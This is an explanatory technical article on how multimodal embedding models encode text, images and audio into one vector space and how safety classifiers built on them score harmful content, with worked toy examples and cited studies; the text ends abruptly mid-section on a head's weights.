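# Safety classification with shared embeddings of text, images and audio

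## What a shared-space safety classifier is

A shared-space safety classifier is a content filter that handles text, images and audio with the same models. A large model turns each item into a list of numbers, and a small model uses only those numbers to classify the item as harmful or not. Platforms can use the filter to screen uploads, and AI developers can use it to screen training data or user prompts. The operator's policy defines what counts as harmful, which may be pornography for one filter and slurs or weapons sales for another.

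### From a post to a decision

A post offering a handgun for sale might contain a photograph of the gun with a price tag, a caption, and a voice message in which the seller repeats the offer. A computer stores these as a grid of pixels, a string of characters and a waveform, which can't be compared directly in any obvious way.

An encoder, usually a large neural network, converts each part into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the content. Some pipelines have a separate encoder for each modality, or kind of input, such as text, image, audio or video. Others run every modality through one network, such as Google's Gemini Embedding 2. That model splits any input into small units called tokens, computes a vector for each token, and averages those vectors into one (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*).

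A projector then maps the encoder's output into the shared space, where vectors from different modalities can be compared. The projector is a small trained network and can be as simple as a single matrix multiplication. In Gemini Embedding 2, the resulting vector has 3,072 numbers. Suppose it had only two, and that the first rose with how much an item concerned weapons and the second with how much it concerned selling. The dimensions of real embeddings rarely have a meaning anyone can name. The table gives invented numbers for the three parts of the post and for a museum's photograph of a similar gun.

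| Item | Vector after the projector | Length | After normalisation | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the post | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.73 |
| Caption | (5, 12) | 13 | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.30 |
| Voice message | (20, 21) | 29 | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.78 |
| Museum photograph | (24, 7) | 25 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.10 |

Normalisation divides each vector by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (also called the L2 norm). The photograph in the post has a vector of length √(16 + 9) = 5. After normalisation, every vector has length 1 and only its direction remains, so in two dimensions all four items lie on a circle. Before normalisation, the voice message's vector was almost six times as long as the photograph's.

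Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, it equals their dot product, so the two photographs have a similarity of 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.94. In real embeddings, the similarity between a picture and its caption can be far lower. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images, reports keeping English pairs only if their cosine similarity was above 0.28.

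The classification head is the small model that turns the vector into a harm score. In the toy example, it multiplies both numbers by 20, adds the results, subtracts 27, and converts the total *s* to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). The photograph in the post has a total of 16 + 12 − 27 = 1, which becomes a score of 0.73. The museum's picture has a total of −2.2, which becomes 0.10. The score is highest when the vector points midway between "weapons" and "selling", and it falls on either side. Heads used in practice are often only slightly more complex. The one in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) has two hidden layers between the vector and the sigmoid. Developers can train the head alone and leave the encoder frozen, meaning that they do not change its parameters.

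The last component is the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the photograph and the voice message but not the caption. The operator must also decide how to classify the post as a whole. The operator can flag the post if any part exceeds the threshold, or average the three vectors, normalise the average and score it once, which here gives 0.76. If the model accepts mixed input, the operator can instead embed the whole post as a single vector.

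### Measuring the errors

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a test set holds four harmful items, with scores of 0.78, 0.73, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones, with scores of 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is three in four and the false positive rate is one in five. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the remaining harmful item but doubles the false positive rate to two in five.

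AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toy test set has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. The harmful item scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

These figures can overstate how well a filter works in practice, because harmful items are usually rare. *LAION-5B* reports a recall of 96.45% and a false positive rate of 7.96% for an early classifier of sexual images, which was a conventional image network without a shared space. If one image in a hundred were sexual, a million images would yield about 9,600 correct flags and nearly 79,000 wrong ones. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem either. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang,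 Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.85 for a conventional classifier tested at TikTok on 25 emerging trends in harmful video. The same classifier scored only 0.35 out of 1 on a stricter measure, which summarizes the share of flags that are correct as recall rises.

All of this also treats human labels as the truth, but people disagree. For *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers labelled almost 13,000 images as safe, unsafe or unusable. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

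### Why builders want one space

The simplest reason to use a shared space is that one classifier head can serve several media. Without a shared space, a platform needs separate classifiers for text, images and audio, each with its own training data and thresholds to maintain. *Fusion Embedding* (Tonmoy and Hoque, 2026) makes the parallel case for search, where a single index can answer queries in any medium.

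The supply of labels probably matters more. Researchers have collected large sets of toxic comments and harmful prompts in writing, but *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) found "extremely few speech datasets with toxicity labels". The team commissioned labels for recordings in 30 languages. Because their encoders place a sentence and its spoken form in one space, they could train a single head, with about 600,000 parameters, on both labelled recordings and labelled written comments. The space also covers many languages. A head trained only on English and Spanish labels worked on the other 28 languages, and adding labels from those languages improved the results by just 2% on average.

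Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a head to detect harmful spoken prompts without any labelled recordings. They converted labelled text prompts to audio with a speech synthesiser and trained the head on the result, reaching 93% accuracy. (Their vectors come from inside a language model that accepts speech, a variant of the design.) Text labels can replace audio labels in this way only where the harm is in the words. A synthetic voice reading out a harmful sentence can't teach a head to recognise a scream, or a child's voice in a sexual conversation. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, treat such cases as central to audio safety, and note that labels covering both the sound and the words are expensive to collect at scale.

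Sharing an encoder also saves computing, because the encoder does nearly all of it and its output can be stored and reused. Embedding the images in LAION-5B took a week on 32 high-end graphics processors and produced nine terabytes of vectors. The dataset's search index, sexual-content tags and watermark tags were all built from those vectors. A new policy would need a new head, but not another pass over billions of images. At TikTok, Liang and colleagues built a system that doesn't need a new head either. It stores vectors of a few known examples of a harmful trend and flags new videos by their cosine similarity to those examples. It could respond to a new trend within a day, whereas retraining a classifier took five days on average.

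### The alternatives, and some history

A cascade first converts audio or images to text, by speech recognition or automatic captioning, and then classifies the text. A guard model is a language model trained to read content and write a safety verdict. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built one called *OmniGuard*, which covers text, images, video and audio and explains its decisions. It is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' system of the same name.

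The cascade is simple and can reuse good text classifiers, but it loses whatever the transcript leaves out. In a search task with spoken queries, Shanbhogue and colleagues found that embedding the recording directly scored 74.0 out of 100, while transcribing it first scored 70.4. The gap is modest, and the task was finding documents, not detecting harm. Guard models tend to need more compute per item because each check runs a second large model. Operators can combine the designs. *PGuard* (2026) describes production systems that screen everything with a lightweight check and pass selected cases to a judge that needs more compute.

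The shared space for pictures and words became practical with CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained its two encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that a picture's vector would lie close to that of its own caption. Developers of image filters soon adopted the image encoder. By 2022 the LAION-5B team had replaced its conventional classifier with a small head on CLIP vectors, and CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the parent model of the filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Four of the five common image filters that Qu and colleagues tested in 2024 were built on CLIP. Since 2025, newer models have put text, images, audio and video into one space. They include Amazon's Nova embedding model, Gemini Embedding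 2 and the much smaller system that Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omni-Embed-Mini*, which has 935 million parameters. The model that Mistral released on November 30, 2026 takes images, video and text, but not audio. CLIP is still in use, and *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes encoders of its kind as the basis of many current systems.

### Closeness and harm

CLIP's training rewarded matching pictures to their captions, not telling harmful content from harmless, and the toy example shows why that could matter. The museum's photograph has a similarity of 0.94 to the photograph in the gun seller's post, while the post's own caption has a similarity of only 0.86. Similarity alone would therefore rank the museum's photograph as closer to the offence than the seller's caption. The head still classifies the museum's photograph correctly because its weights, which a real system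 would learn from labelled examples, separate harmful items from harmless ones. A head can do that only if the encoder gives the two kinds of item distinguishable embeddings.

Liang and colleagues have some evidence on how much this matters in practice. They trained several embedding models on the same TikTok videos and measured what share of the 200 top-ranked results were correct for each of four moderation tasks. The share ranged from 9% to 56% with CLIP's training method, and from 69% to 89% with a method that used risk labels to decide which videos belong together. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because a third method, which used no labels and learned from altered views of the same video, reached 65% to 82%. Without risk labels, then, an encoder's measure of closeness can match harm fairly well or very badly.

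Content that is harmless on its own can also be harmful in combination. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the words "I want to fly" beside a picture of a person standing on a rooftop, which together suggest suicide. There is no reason to expect the vector for either the words or the picture to lie near other content about self-harm. Developers therefore have to ask at every stage, from training the encoder to choosing the threshold, when closeness in the shared space tracks harm.

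## How text, images and sound are encoded and trained into one space

Most current encoders are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of vectors and repeatedly update each one with information from the others. Because a transformer can't process a grid of pixels or a waveform directly, the pipeline cuts every input into tokens, each represented by a vector. This step discards part of the input, and no classification head can recover it.

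### Cutting up the input

Text loses less information in encoding than images or sound. A tokeniser splits the string into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. Problems arise only when the text is too long for the encoder. Mistral reports that most open encoders for images and text stop at 32 to 77 tokens, or a few dozen words. Gemini Embedding 2 accepted 8,192 tokens at its launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google unifies text, image, video, and audio in a single vector space*. If a platform cuts a long post to fit an encoder's 77-token limit, an offer of a gun in the last paragraph never reaches the classification head.

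Image encoders usually shrink a picture to a fixed size, cut it into a grid of square patches, and multiply the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a token. One version of CLIP takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. A phone photograph often has 12 million pixels, and shrinking it to this size leaves only about 113,000, so a price tag or the label on a pill bottle may become unreadable.

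How much this matters depends on the picture. Shanbhogue and colleagues compared this version of CLIP with one that takes smaller pictures, 224 pixels wide. With the larger input, the right text was among the first five results in 47% of searches with microscope images, up from 44%, and in 32% of searches with astronomical images, up from 29%. The larger input made no real difference in matching photographs of food with their ingredients. Some newer models avoid the fixed size. Mistral's model processes pictures at their original resolution, and *EmbeddingGemma 2*, the technical report on an open Google model, describes an adjustable limit on the number of tokens per picture. More tokens require more computing, so an operator who screens millions of uploads has a reason to keep the limit low.

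A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. Tonmoy and Hoque use 16,000 measurements a second on a single channel, a rate that can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz. Software then converts the recording to spectrograms, grids that show the energy in each frequency band at each moment. Each spectrogram has 128 bands and covers a 30-second window. An audio encoder produces about 25 vectors for each second of audio, or 750 per window, and a small network condenses those into 64 tokens. The system accepts at most eight windows, so anything after the fourth minute needs a separate vector.

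In Omni-Embed-Mini, Kurpath and colleagues run two audio encoders side by side, Whisper, which was built for speech recognition, and Dasheng, which learned from general sound without labels. Each produces 128 tokens for 30 seconds of audio. The team alternates tokens from the two encoders, so that each pair covers the same quarter of a second. They want the transformer to combine the words with the way they sound, but they didn't test whether alternating the tokens helps.

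Video loses the most information because encoders generally process only a few sampled frames. Shanbhogue and colleagues tested Gemini Embedding 2 with one frame per second, up to 32 frames. Clubic's *Mistral ouvre Clipstral, une IA capable de retrouver photos et vidéos* reports that Mistral trained and tested its model with 16 frames per clip. In a two-minute video, 16 evenly spaced frames are about 7.5 seconds apart, so a blow or a brief flash of nudity can fall between them. Operators can cut a long video into shorter clips, but they then have more vectors to compute and score.

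Some models also don't process a video's soundtrack directly. Mistral's model doesn't accept audio. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for the Chinese platform WeChat that takes in speech only as a transcript. A filter built on either would miss the sound of a gunshot off camera.

### From many tokens to one vector

The transformer passes the tokens through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight to give every other token when updating each token's vector. The output is still one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to a single vector for the whole item.

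Gemini Embedding 2 averages the vectors, a method known as mean pooling. Its attention runs in both directions, so every token can draw on the whole input. The linear projection that follows uses a matrix *W* whose entries start out random and change during training. With *L* output vectors, the embedding is

*e* = *W* · (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h*<sub>*L*</sub>) / *L*

Many other models start from a language model that writes from left to right. Its attention is causal, meaning that each token draws only on itself and those before it, so only the last token can reflect the entire input. Developers therefore keep only the last token's vector. Tonmoy and Hoque do this, as do Kurpath and colleagues and the Alibaba models described in *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). The Ovis models have no projection after pooling, so the version that accepts audio produces vectors with 2,048 dimensions,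 the same as the language model inside it. In Omni-Embed-Mini and Fusion Embedding, the projector comes earlier, converting the audio encoder's output into tokens that the language model can process alongside words.

Last-token pooling can produce more than one embedding in a single run. Zhou and colleagues collect each embedding from a special token added only for that purpose. If one token follows a video and another follows its transcript, the first gives a vector for the pictures alone and the second a vector for the pictures and speech together, and a safety filter could score both.

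Every method encodes a two-word caption and a ten-page document as vectors of the same size. *Ovis-Embedding* notes that any single-vector model will give nearly identical embeddings to two documents that differ in only one condition. Tonmoy and Hoque measured a cosine similarity of 0.976 between "a woman gives a speech" and "a man gives a speech" in their space. Safety decisions often depend on differences this small, such as whether a gun is a toy or whether a message asks how to treat an overdose or how to cause one. A head can still use a small difference if its direction is consistent.

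### The contrastive loss

Nothing so far makes a picture's vector comparable with a sentence's. Contrastive training does that, by raising the similarity of matching pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. Take a batch of *B* pictures, each with its own caption. Let *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the cosine similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, so that *s*<sub>*ii*</sub> belongs to a true pair. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

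*L*<sub>picture→text</sub> = −(1/*B*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [ exp(*s*<sub>*ii*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*ij*</sub>/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption out of all *B* captions in the batch, and τ is the temperature. A second loss, *L*<sub>text→picture</sub>, has the same form but uses the probability of the correct picture for each caption. In the symmetric version, which Tonmoy and Hoque use for recordings and captions, the total loss is the average of the two.

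Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and of 0.20 and 0.10 to two other captions. At a temperature of 0.07, dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 4.29, 2.86 and 1.43, and the exponentials of these are 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. The true caption gets a probability of 72.7/94.3 = 0.77, and the picture adds −log 0.77 = 0.26 to the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the divided values are 30, 20 and 10. The true caption's exponential is then about 22,000 (e<sup>10</sup>) times the next largest, so its probability is over 0.9999 and the loss is close to zero.

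The temperature is necessary because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. In a batch of 1,024 pairs with a temperature of 1, which leaves the similarities unchanged, even a perfect model, with a similarity of 1 for the true pair and 0 for the other 1,023, would assign the right caption a probability of only 0.3%. The loss would stay high, and training would keep pushing for more separation than the space allows. Developers often let training adjust the temperature along with the model's other parameters. Tonmoy and Hoque start it at 0.07 and don't let it fall below 0.01.

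A low temperature also means that training can stop pulling true pairs together while their similarities are still low. As a true pair's similarity rises, the loss falls at a rate of (1 − *p*)/τ, where *p* is the probability of the correct caption. In the worked row, this rate is about 3.3 at a temperature of 0.07 and 0.005 at 0.01. At 0.01, bringing the picture and its caption closer would barely reduce the loss, even though their similarity is only 0.30.

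The loss depends only on differences between similarities. If 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 became 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, each exponential would grow by the same factor, e<sup>0.6/τ</sup>, which cancels out of the fraction, so the probabilities wouldn't change at either temperature. Training rewards putting the right caption ahead of the wrong ones by a margin that the temperature sets, whatever the absolute level of the similarities. That helps explain how 0.28 could be treated as a sign of a good match in LAION-5B. It also allows for the modality gap, in which pictures and sentences occupy separate regions of the space. For a safety filter, a raw similarity of 0.3 means little until someone has measured what similarities are typical for that encoder and that pair of modalities.

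### What the batch contains

The loss compares each correct pair with wrong answers, so what the encoder learns depends on which wrong answers are used. If a batch mixes different kinds of material, the encoder can often rule out a wrong answer by its modality, length or style rather than its meaning. *Ovis-Embedding* describes this shortcut. To discourage it, the team draws each small batch from a single dataset in the second stage of training. Each Gemini Embedding 2 batch likewise contains a single task.

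Developers also add hard negatives, which are wrong answers chosen to resemble the right one. Zhou and colleagues have language models write plausible but incorrect texts, and use earlier versions of their encoder to find look-alike pictures. For some of its text data, the Ovis team takes a document that meets several conditions and rewrites it so that it fails exactly one. Such examples train the encoder to represent details that pooling would otherwise blur. An encoder that was never trained to tell a real gun from a replica may not separate them well.

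The opposite problem can arise when two captions in a batch describe the same kind of scene, because the loss still treats one of them as a mistake. Tonmoy and Hoque had a similar problem when they compared each recording with every caption in their training set. Results got worse as the set grew from 484,000 to 592,000 pairs, probably because the added captions were close to existing ones, although the mix of sources had also changed. Ignoring near-identical captions and softening the targets reversed part of the decline.

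### Scoring each pair separately

SigLIP, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, replaces the choice among captions with a yes-or-no question about each pair. Write *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and let σ be the sigmoid function from the toy classifier. The loss is

*L* = −(1/*B*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log σ( *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> (*s*<sub>*ij*</sub>/τ + *b*) )

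The bias *b* is a single number that training adjusts along with the temperature. If τ is 0.01 and *b* is −25, the three similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give 5, −5 and −15, which the sigmoid turns into match probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and practically zero. If all three similarities were 0.60 higher, every pair would get a match probability of almost 1. The contrastive loss above would not change, but the SigLIP loss would become enormous.

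So SigLIP sets one boundary for all pairs, here at a similarity of 0.25. That boundary still needn't be high, because its position depends on a bias learned in training. It separates matching pairs from mismatched ones, so an operator can't reuse it as a threshold for harm. SigLIP's main practical advantage is that it works well with small batches, because each pair's score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Kurpath and colleagues chose it for this reason for a training run on eight graphics processors.

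They add a second term that, unlike the first, rewards high absolute similarity. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of each picture, recording or video and a fixed target vector, so training keeps moving the embedding toward the target until the two coincide. Low similarities therefore result from the particular loss used, and developers can choose another.

### Separate encoders and a common anchor

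The oldest of the current designs uses separate encoders that are connected only through the training loss. CLIP and SigLIP use this design for images and text, and CLAP, a family of models from 2023 onwards, uses it for audio and written descriptions of that audio. Mistral Multimodal Embed, the open model from November 2026, also keeps its encoders separate. Of its 1.24 billion parameters, 409 million are in the image encoder, 50 million in an added video component and 783 million in the text encoder.

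Separate encoders run quickly and are easy to replace, but neither has access to the other's input. A CLIP-style system embeds "I want to fly" and the picture of the rooftop independently, so the head must detect the connection from two finished vectors. Combining CLIP and CLAP doesn't give a developer a shared space for pictures and sound either. Each has its own text encoder, trained from a different starting point, so vectors from one can't be meaningfully compared with vectors from the other.

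ImageBind, which Meta's researchers published in 2023, solved that problem by using images as the anchor for the other modalities. As Kurpath and colleagues describe it, the team froze a trained CLIP-style image encoder, then trained an encoder for each additional modality to match the vectors of images that naturally occur with it. They paired sound with frames from the same video, and depth measurements with photographs taken alongside them. The sound encoder was never trained to match text, but its vectors became comparable with text vectors because both had been fitted to images.

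LanguageBind, a successor, uses text as the anchor. Tonmoy and Hoque found that its released audio and image versions each contain their own retrained copy of the text encoder, and that the copies have diverged. The two copies' embeddings of identical captions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.553, so text no longer gives audio and images a common anchor.

### Adding sound to a frozen model

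Fusion Embedding, which Tonmoy and Hoque's team presented in July 2026, prevents the drift by never changing the anchor. The base is an open two-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series that already embeds text, pictures and video in one space. The team froze both this model and an audio encoder from another Qwen model, and trained only a 16.4-million-parameter connector between them. The connector feeds 64 tokens into the base where word tokens would normally go, and the base processes them like any other input.

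For training, the frozen base embeds each recording's caption once. The connector then learns to produce tokens for the recording that the same base turns into a vector similar to the caption's. The main run used 484,372 captioned recordings and took about five hours on one graphics processor.

A second version adds small trainable networks, called adapters, inside the base's 28 layers. A switch turns them on only when the input contains sound. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) proves that an input without sound goes through the original computation, so its vector is bit-for-bit identical to the one the base produces. This guarantee doesn't cover an input that combines text with sound, because the adapters then act on the text tokens too.

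This helps a platform that already runs a safety head on the base's text and picture vectors, because adding audio leaves every existing score unchanged and the operator doesn't have to recompute stored vectors or revalidate old thresholds. The drawback is weaker audio performance. On AudioCaps, a test that matches recordings to human descriptions, the second version ranked a correct description in the top ten for 74% of recordings. Specialist models that train both encoders have reported scores of 91% to 93%, although on slightly different versions of the test.

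Users of a frozen model also have to keep the input format from its original training. For the Qwen base, that format is a template that surrounds each item with an instruction and markers for conversation turns. One early checkpoint scored 63% on AudioCaps with the template and 37% without it. A safety team that omits the template could easily conclude that the encoder is bad.

Omni-Embed-Mini, published in October 2026, comes in two sizes. The version with 2.3 billion parameters, like Fusion Embedding, adds audio to a frozen model for text and pictures. The version with 935 million parameters freezes only a text model and attaches everything else to it. In both, a larger model writes a long, detailed caption for every training item, and the frozen base embeds that caption. The resulting vector is the fixed target described above, which the embedding of the picture or recording is trained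 to match.

The scores depended heavily on how detailed the captions were. In a test on the smaller model, Kurpath and colleagues replaced the long captions with the shorter ones that came with the datasets. The average score for speech, sound, pictures and video dropped from 30.8 to 23.8 out of 100. The video score fell from 18.8 to 4.7, since a short caption leaves out most of what happens in a clip. Speech lost less than three points, presumably because its original captions were transcripts that already contained most of the content.

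The team also tested whether freezing the base was worthwhile. Allowing small changes to the base of the 935-million-parameter model lowered text performance by 3.1 points but improved every other modality by 1.1 to 5.7 points. In the larger model, the same change made every modality worse, and speech fell by more than ten points. Freezing therefore has a drawback in the small model and apparently none in the larger one, though two models are little evidence for a general rule.

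### One model for every modality

Gemini Embedding 2 starts from Gemini, a language model that already handles text, pictures, video and sound, and retrains it to produce embeddings. The first stage uses very many loosely matched pairs of text, pictures and code. The second stage adds audio, video, documents and, for many tasks, hard negatives. Finally, the team averages the parameters of several finished training runs, which gives more even performance than any single run. Because all modalities share the same layers, the model can relate a picture to the words beside it before pooling.

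Ovis-Embedding-Omni-3B, released in September 2026, follows the same plan with an open Qwen model. The team removed the part that generates speech. They began training with small, restricted changes to the parameters, because changing all of them from the start damaged what the model already knew. They then moved to full training, and in the last stage the model learned to reproduce the similarity rankings of stronger specialist models. In October, Google released an open alternative for text, images, audio and video, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026). It has about 440 million parameters by Mistral's count, which makes it small enough for screening on a user's own device.

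*Ovis-Embedding* argues that a model which gets audio late has to fit sound into a geometry that formed without it, and may lose fine distinctions. Its results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The model scored 50.1 out of 100 on the audio part of a broad benchmark, against 43.2 for the next best, LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B. But according to Kurpath and colleagues, that runner-up is built on a larger version of the same Qwen model. Both had native audio from the beginning, so the lead must come from the data and the training. In Kurpath and colleagues' own comparison, the larger Omni-Embed-Mini scores higher than Gemini Embedding 2 on the average over all modalities, 51.4 to 49.5, but lower on text, speech and other sound. A team that mainly screens voice messages would probably do better with a model that had audio from the start.

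### How sound and pictures meet through text

Fusion Embedding trained the connector to place a recording of a barking dog near sentences about barking dogs. The base already placed photographs of barking dogs near those sentences, so the recording and the photographs should end up near each other, even though this training never paired a recording with a picture.

A recording and a photograph can both be similar to the same caption without being similar to each other. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the caption, each lies about 26 degrees from it, so they are at most 52 degrees apart and their similarity is at least 0.62. But if each has a similarity of 0.3 to the caption, which is closer to what contrastive training produces, each lies about 73 degrees from it. The recording and photograph could then be as much as 145 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.82. Only experiments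 can show whether the link through text works.

Tonmoy and Hoque tested it on 696 video clips by searching for a clip's frame using only its sound. The first version of their model put the right frame among the first ten results in 41.8% of searches, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. The reverse search, from frame to sound, succeeded in 44.0%. They ran other models on the same clips, and the table gives each model's average over both directions, in per cent.

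| Model | Sound was trained against | Sound and picture | Sound and text | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Pictures | 71.9 | 37.6 | 26.3 |
| LanguageBind | Text | 39.0 | 43.9 | 25.2 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Not disclosed | 31.4 | 37.7 | 32.0 |
| Fusion Embedding, first version | Text | 42.9 | 61.0 | 32.5 |
| Fusion Embedding, second version | Text | 41.1 | 67.3 | 32.5 |

Linking sound and pictures through text clearly works, but it is much weaker than training on them together. ImageBind, which was trained on them together, finds the match in 72% of searches. It does worse than the text-linked approach at matching sound with text, which it wasn't directly trained to do. Surprisingly, Gemini Embedding 2, which handles text, images and sound in a single model, comes last on sound and pictures. Tonmoy and Hoque tested it through Google's commercial service with default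 settings in July 2026, so we can't tell from this result whether the model's design is at fault.

Aligning sound better with text doesn't always align it better with pictures. Between two early checkpoints, sound came to match both text and pictures better, even though the pictures' vectors hadn't changed. Further training on AudioCaps then raised the sound-and-text score again, but the sound-and-picture score fell by about a point. These are small changes on one set of clips, from single training runs, and Tonmoy and Hoque treat differences under two points as ties. A developer who trains a head on pictures and hopes to use it on sound would still be wise to test that directly rather than rely on good sound-and-text scores.

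Anything the captions omit is also missing from the link. About three-quarters of the captions for Fusion Embedding's expanded training set came from titles, tags and recording notes, and the team removed nearly 74,000 clips whose notes described no sound at all. Speech is the model's weakest area. Kurpath and colleagues concede that their space may poorly represent sounds and visual patterns that are hard to put into words. A threatening tone of voice is a plausible example.

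### Where harm enters the training

None of these procedures uses labels for harm. The losses are computed from similarities, a temperature and a list of which items belong together. That list comes from captions, search queries, questions with their answers, or frames with their soundtracks. If a batch contains handgun advertisements from two sellers, the contrastive loss treats the first seller's photograph and the second seller's caption as a mismatch and pushes their embeddings apart. It pushes harder than it would for a cake recipe, because the gun caption is more similar to the photograph.

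Encoders still learn information about harm as a by-product of training. To match a photograph of a gun and a price tag to the right caption among hundreds, an encoder has to represent both the gun and the sale. Some training sets also contain category labels. *Ovis-Embedding* turns classification data into pairs, using the category name as the matching text, and a collection of comments labelled as toxic could be added in the same way. Harm would then be one of thousands of categories, with no more weight than any other.

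How well an encoder represents a harm therefore probably depends on whether people usually name that harm when they describe the content. Captions often mention weapons, but they less often say that a joke relies on a slur or that the person in a picture looks underage. Kurpath and colleagues' method makes the problem worse, because a single model wrote all the captions and any blind spot it has recurs throughout the data. If it describes an obscure extremist emblem as "a black geometric design", the picture's target vector is that of a geometric design. The team didn't check the captions against the pictures and recordings, or measure how caption errors affect the vectors.

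## What scaling vectors to unit length does to classification

Normalisation replaces a vector *x* with *u* = *x*/‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is its length. For two normalised vectors *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity (their dot product) also determines the distance between them:

‖*u* − *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2 *u*·*v* = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*)

A higher cosine between unit vectors means a shorter distance, so ranking items by either measure gives the same order. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives the proof. An operator can therefore use search software built for either measure, as long as they convert the threshold. For example, a cosine above 0.80 corresponds to a distance below 0.63.

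Scaling vectors to unit length can change which item is nearest. In the toy example, before normalisation, the caption is nearest to the gun seller's photograph, at a distance of 9.1, followed by the museum's picture at 20.4 and the voice message at 24.1. Normalisation reverses the order, with the voice message at 0.17, the museum's picture at 0.36 and the caption at 0.53, because the raw distances mostly reflected how long the vectors were.

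### What the length can carry

Normalisation discards only one number per item, but that number may be useful. It might seem meaningless in a model trained on cosines, since the loss ignores length. Training changes it anyway. Stretching a vector doesn't alter its cosines, so every correction pushes the vector sideways, at a right angle to itself, and a sideways step makes it longer. (A step of 3 from the tip of a vector of length 4 gives a length of 5.)

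Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that the kinds of input that are common in training tend to get longer vectors. Their image models gave shorter vectors to pictures from a collection they weren't trained on. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on pictures with longer vectors, and human labellers agreed more about them. A safety team could use vector length to identify unfamiliar items and send them to a reviewer, but these results come from image-only models, not CLIP.

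The evidence for CLIP is mixed. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that clean pictures tend to have longer vectors than badly degraded ones, although length also varied with the subject of the picture. Correcting for the subject and combining the result with the picture's similarity to phrases such as "a good photo" raised the average rank correlation with human quality ratings from 0.630 to 0.690. That gain is weak evidence about length, because the correction, as written, divides a vector's entries by their own standard deviation. Doubling the entries also doubles their standard deviation, so normalisation barely changes the corrected score.

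In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) found almost no difference in length between matching and non-matching items in CLIP, and keeping the lengths made matching worse. Length mattered more when they trained a small network on frozen CLIP vectors to classify pictures from a few examples. Keeping each picture's length while normalising the class averages gave 73.1% accuracy, against 69.0% with both normalised. A picture's length multiplies its score for every class equally, so it can't change which class scores highest. The benefit must come from training, where length affects how strongly each example adjusts the network.

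In other cases, removing length helps. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), a study of microscope pictures, reports that length varied with cell density and that removing it improved predictions for all the mutations tested. In *Halt the Hallucination* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, normalisation cut the overlap between the scores of familiar pictures and a set of textures from 0.67 to 0.44. Gains on some other datasets were moderate. Draganov's team found that length carried information about how unfamiliar an input was, but in these two studies it mostly added noise, so an operator can't assume either result for a new encoder.

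A harm head compares one score with a fixed threshold, so a vector's length can change its decision. Suppose a blurred copy of the seller's photograph had a vector in the same direction but 10% shorter. Without normalisation, the weighted sum in the toy head would fall from 28 to 25.2, and after subtracting 27 the score would drop from 0.73 to 0.14. Normalisation removes the difference in length, though real blurring would probably change the direction too.

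### How large the weights have to be

On unit vectors, a linear head with weight vector *w* and bias *b* computes

score = σ(‖*w*‖ cos φ + *b*)

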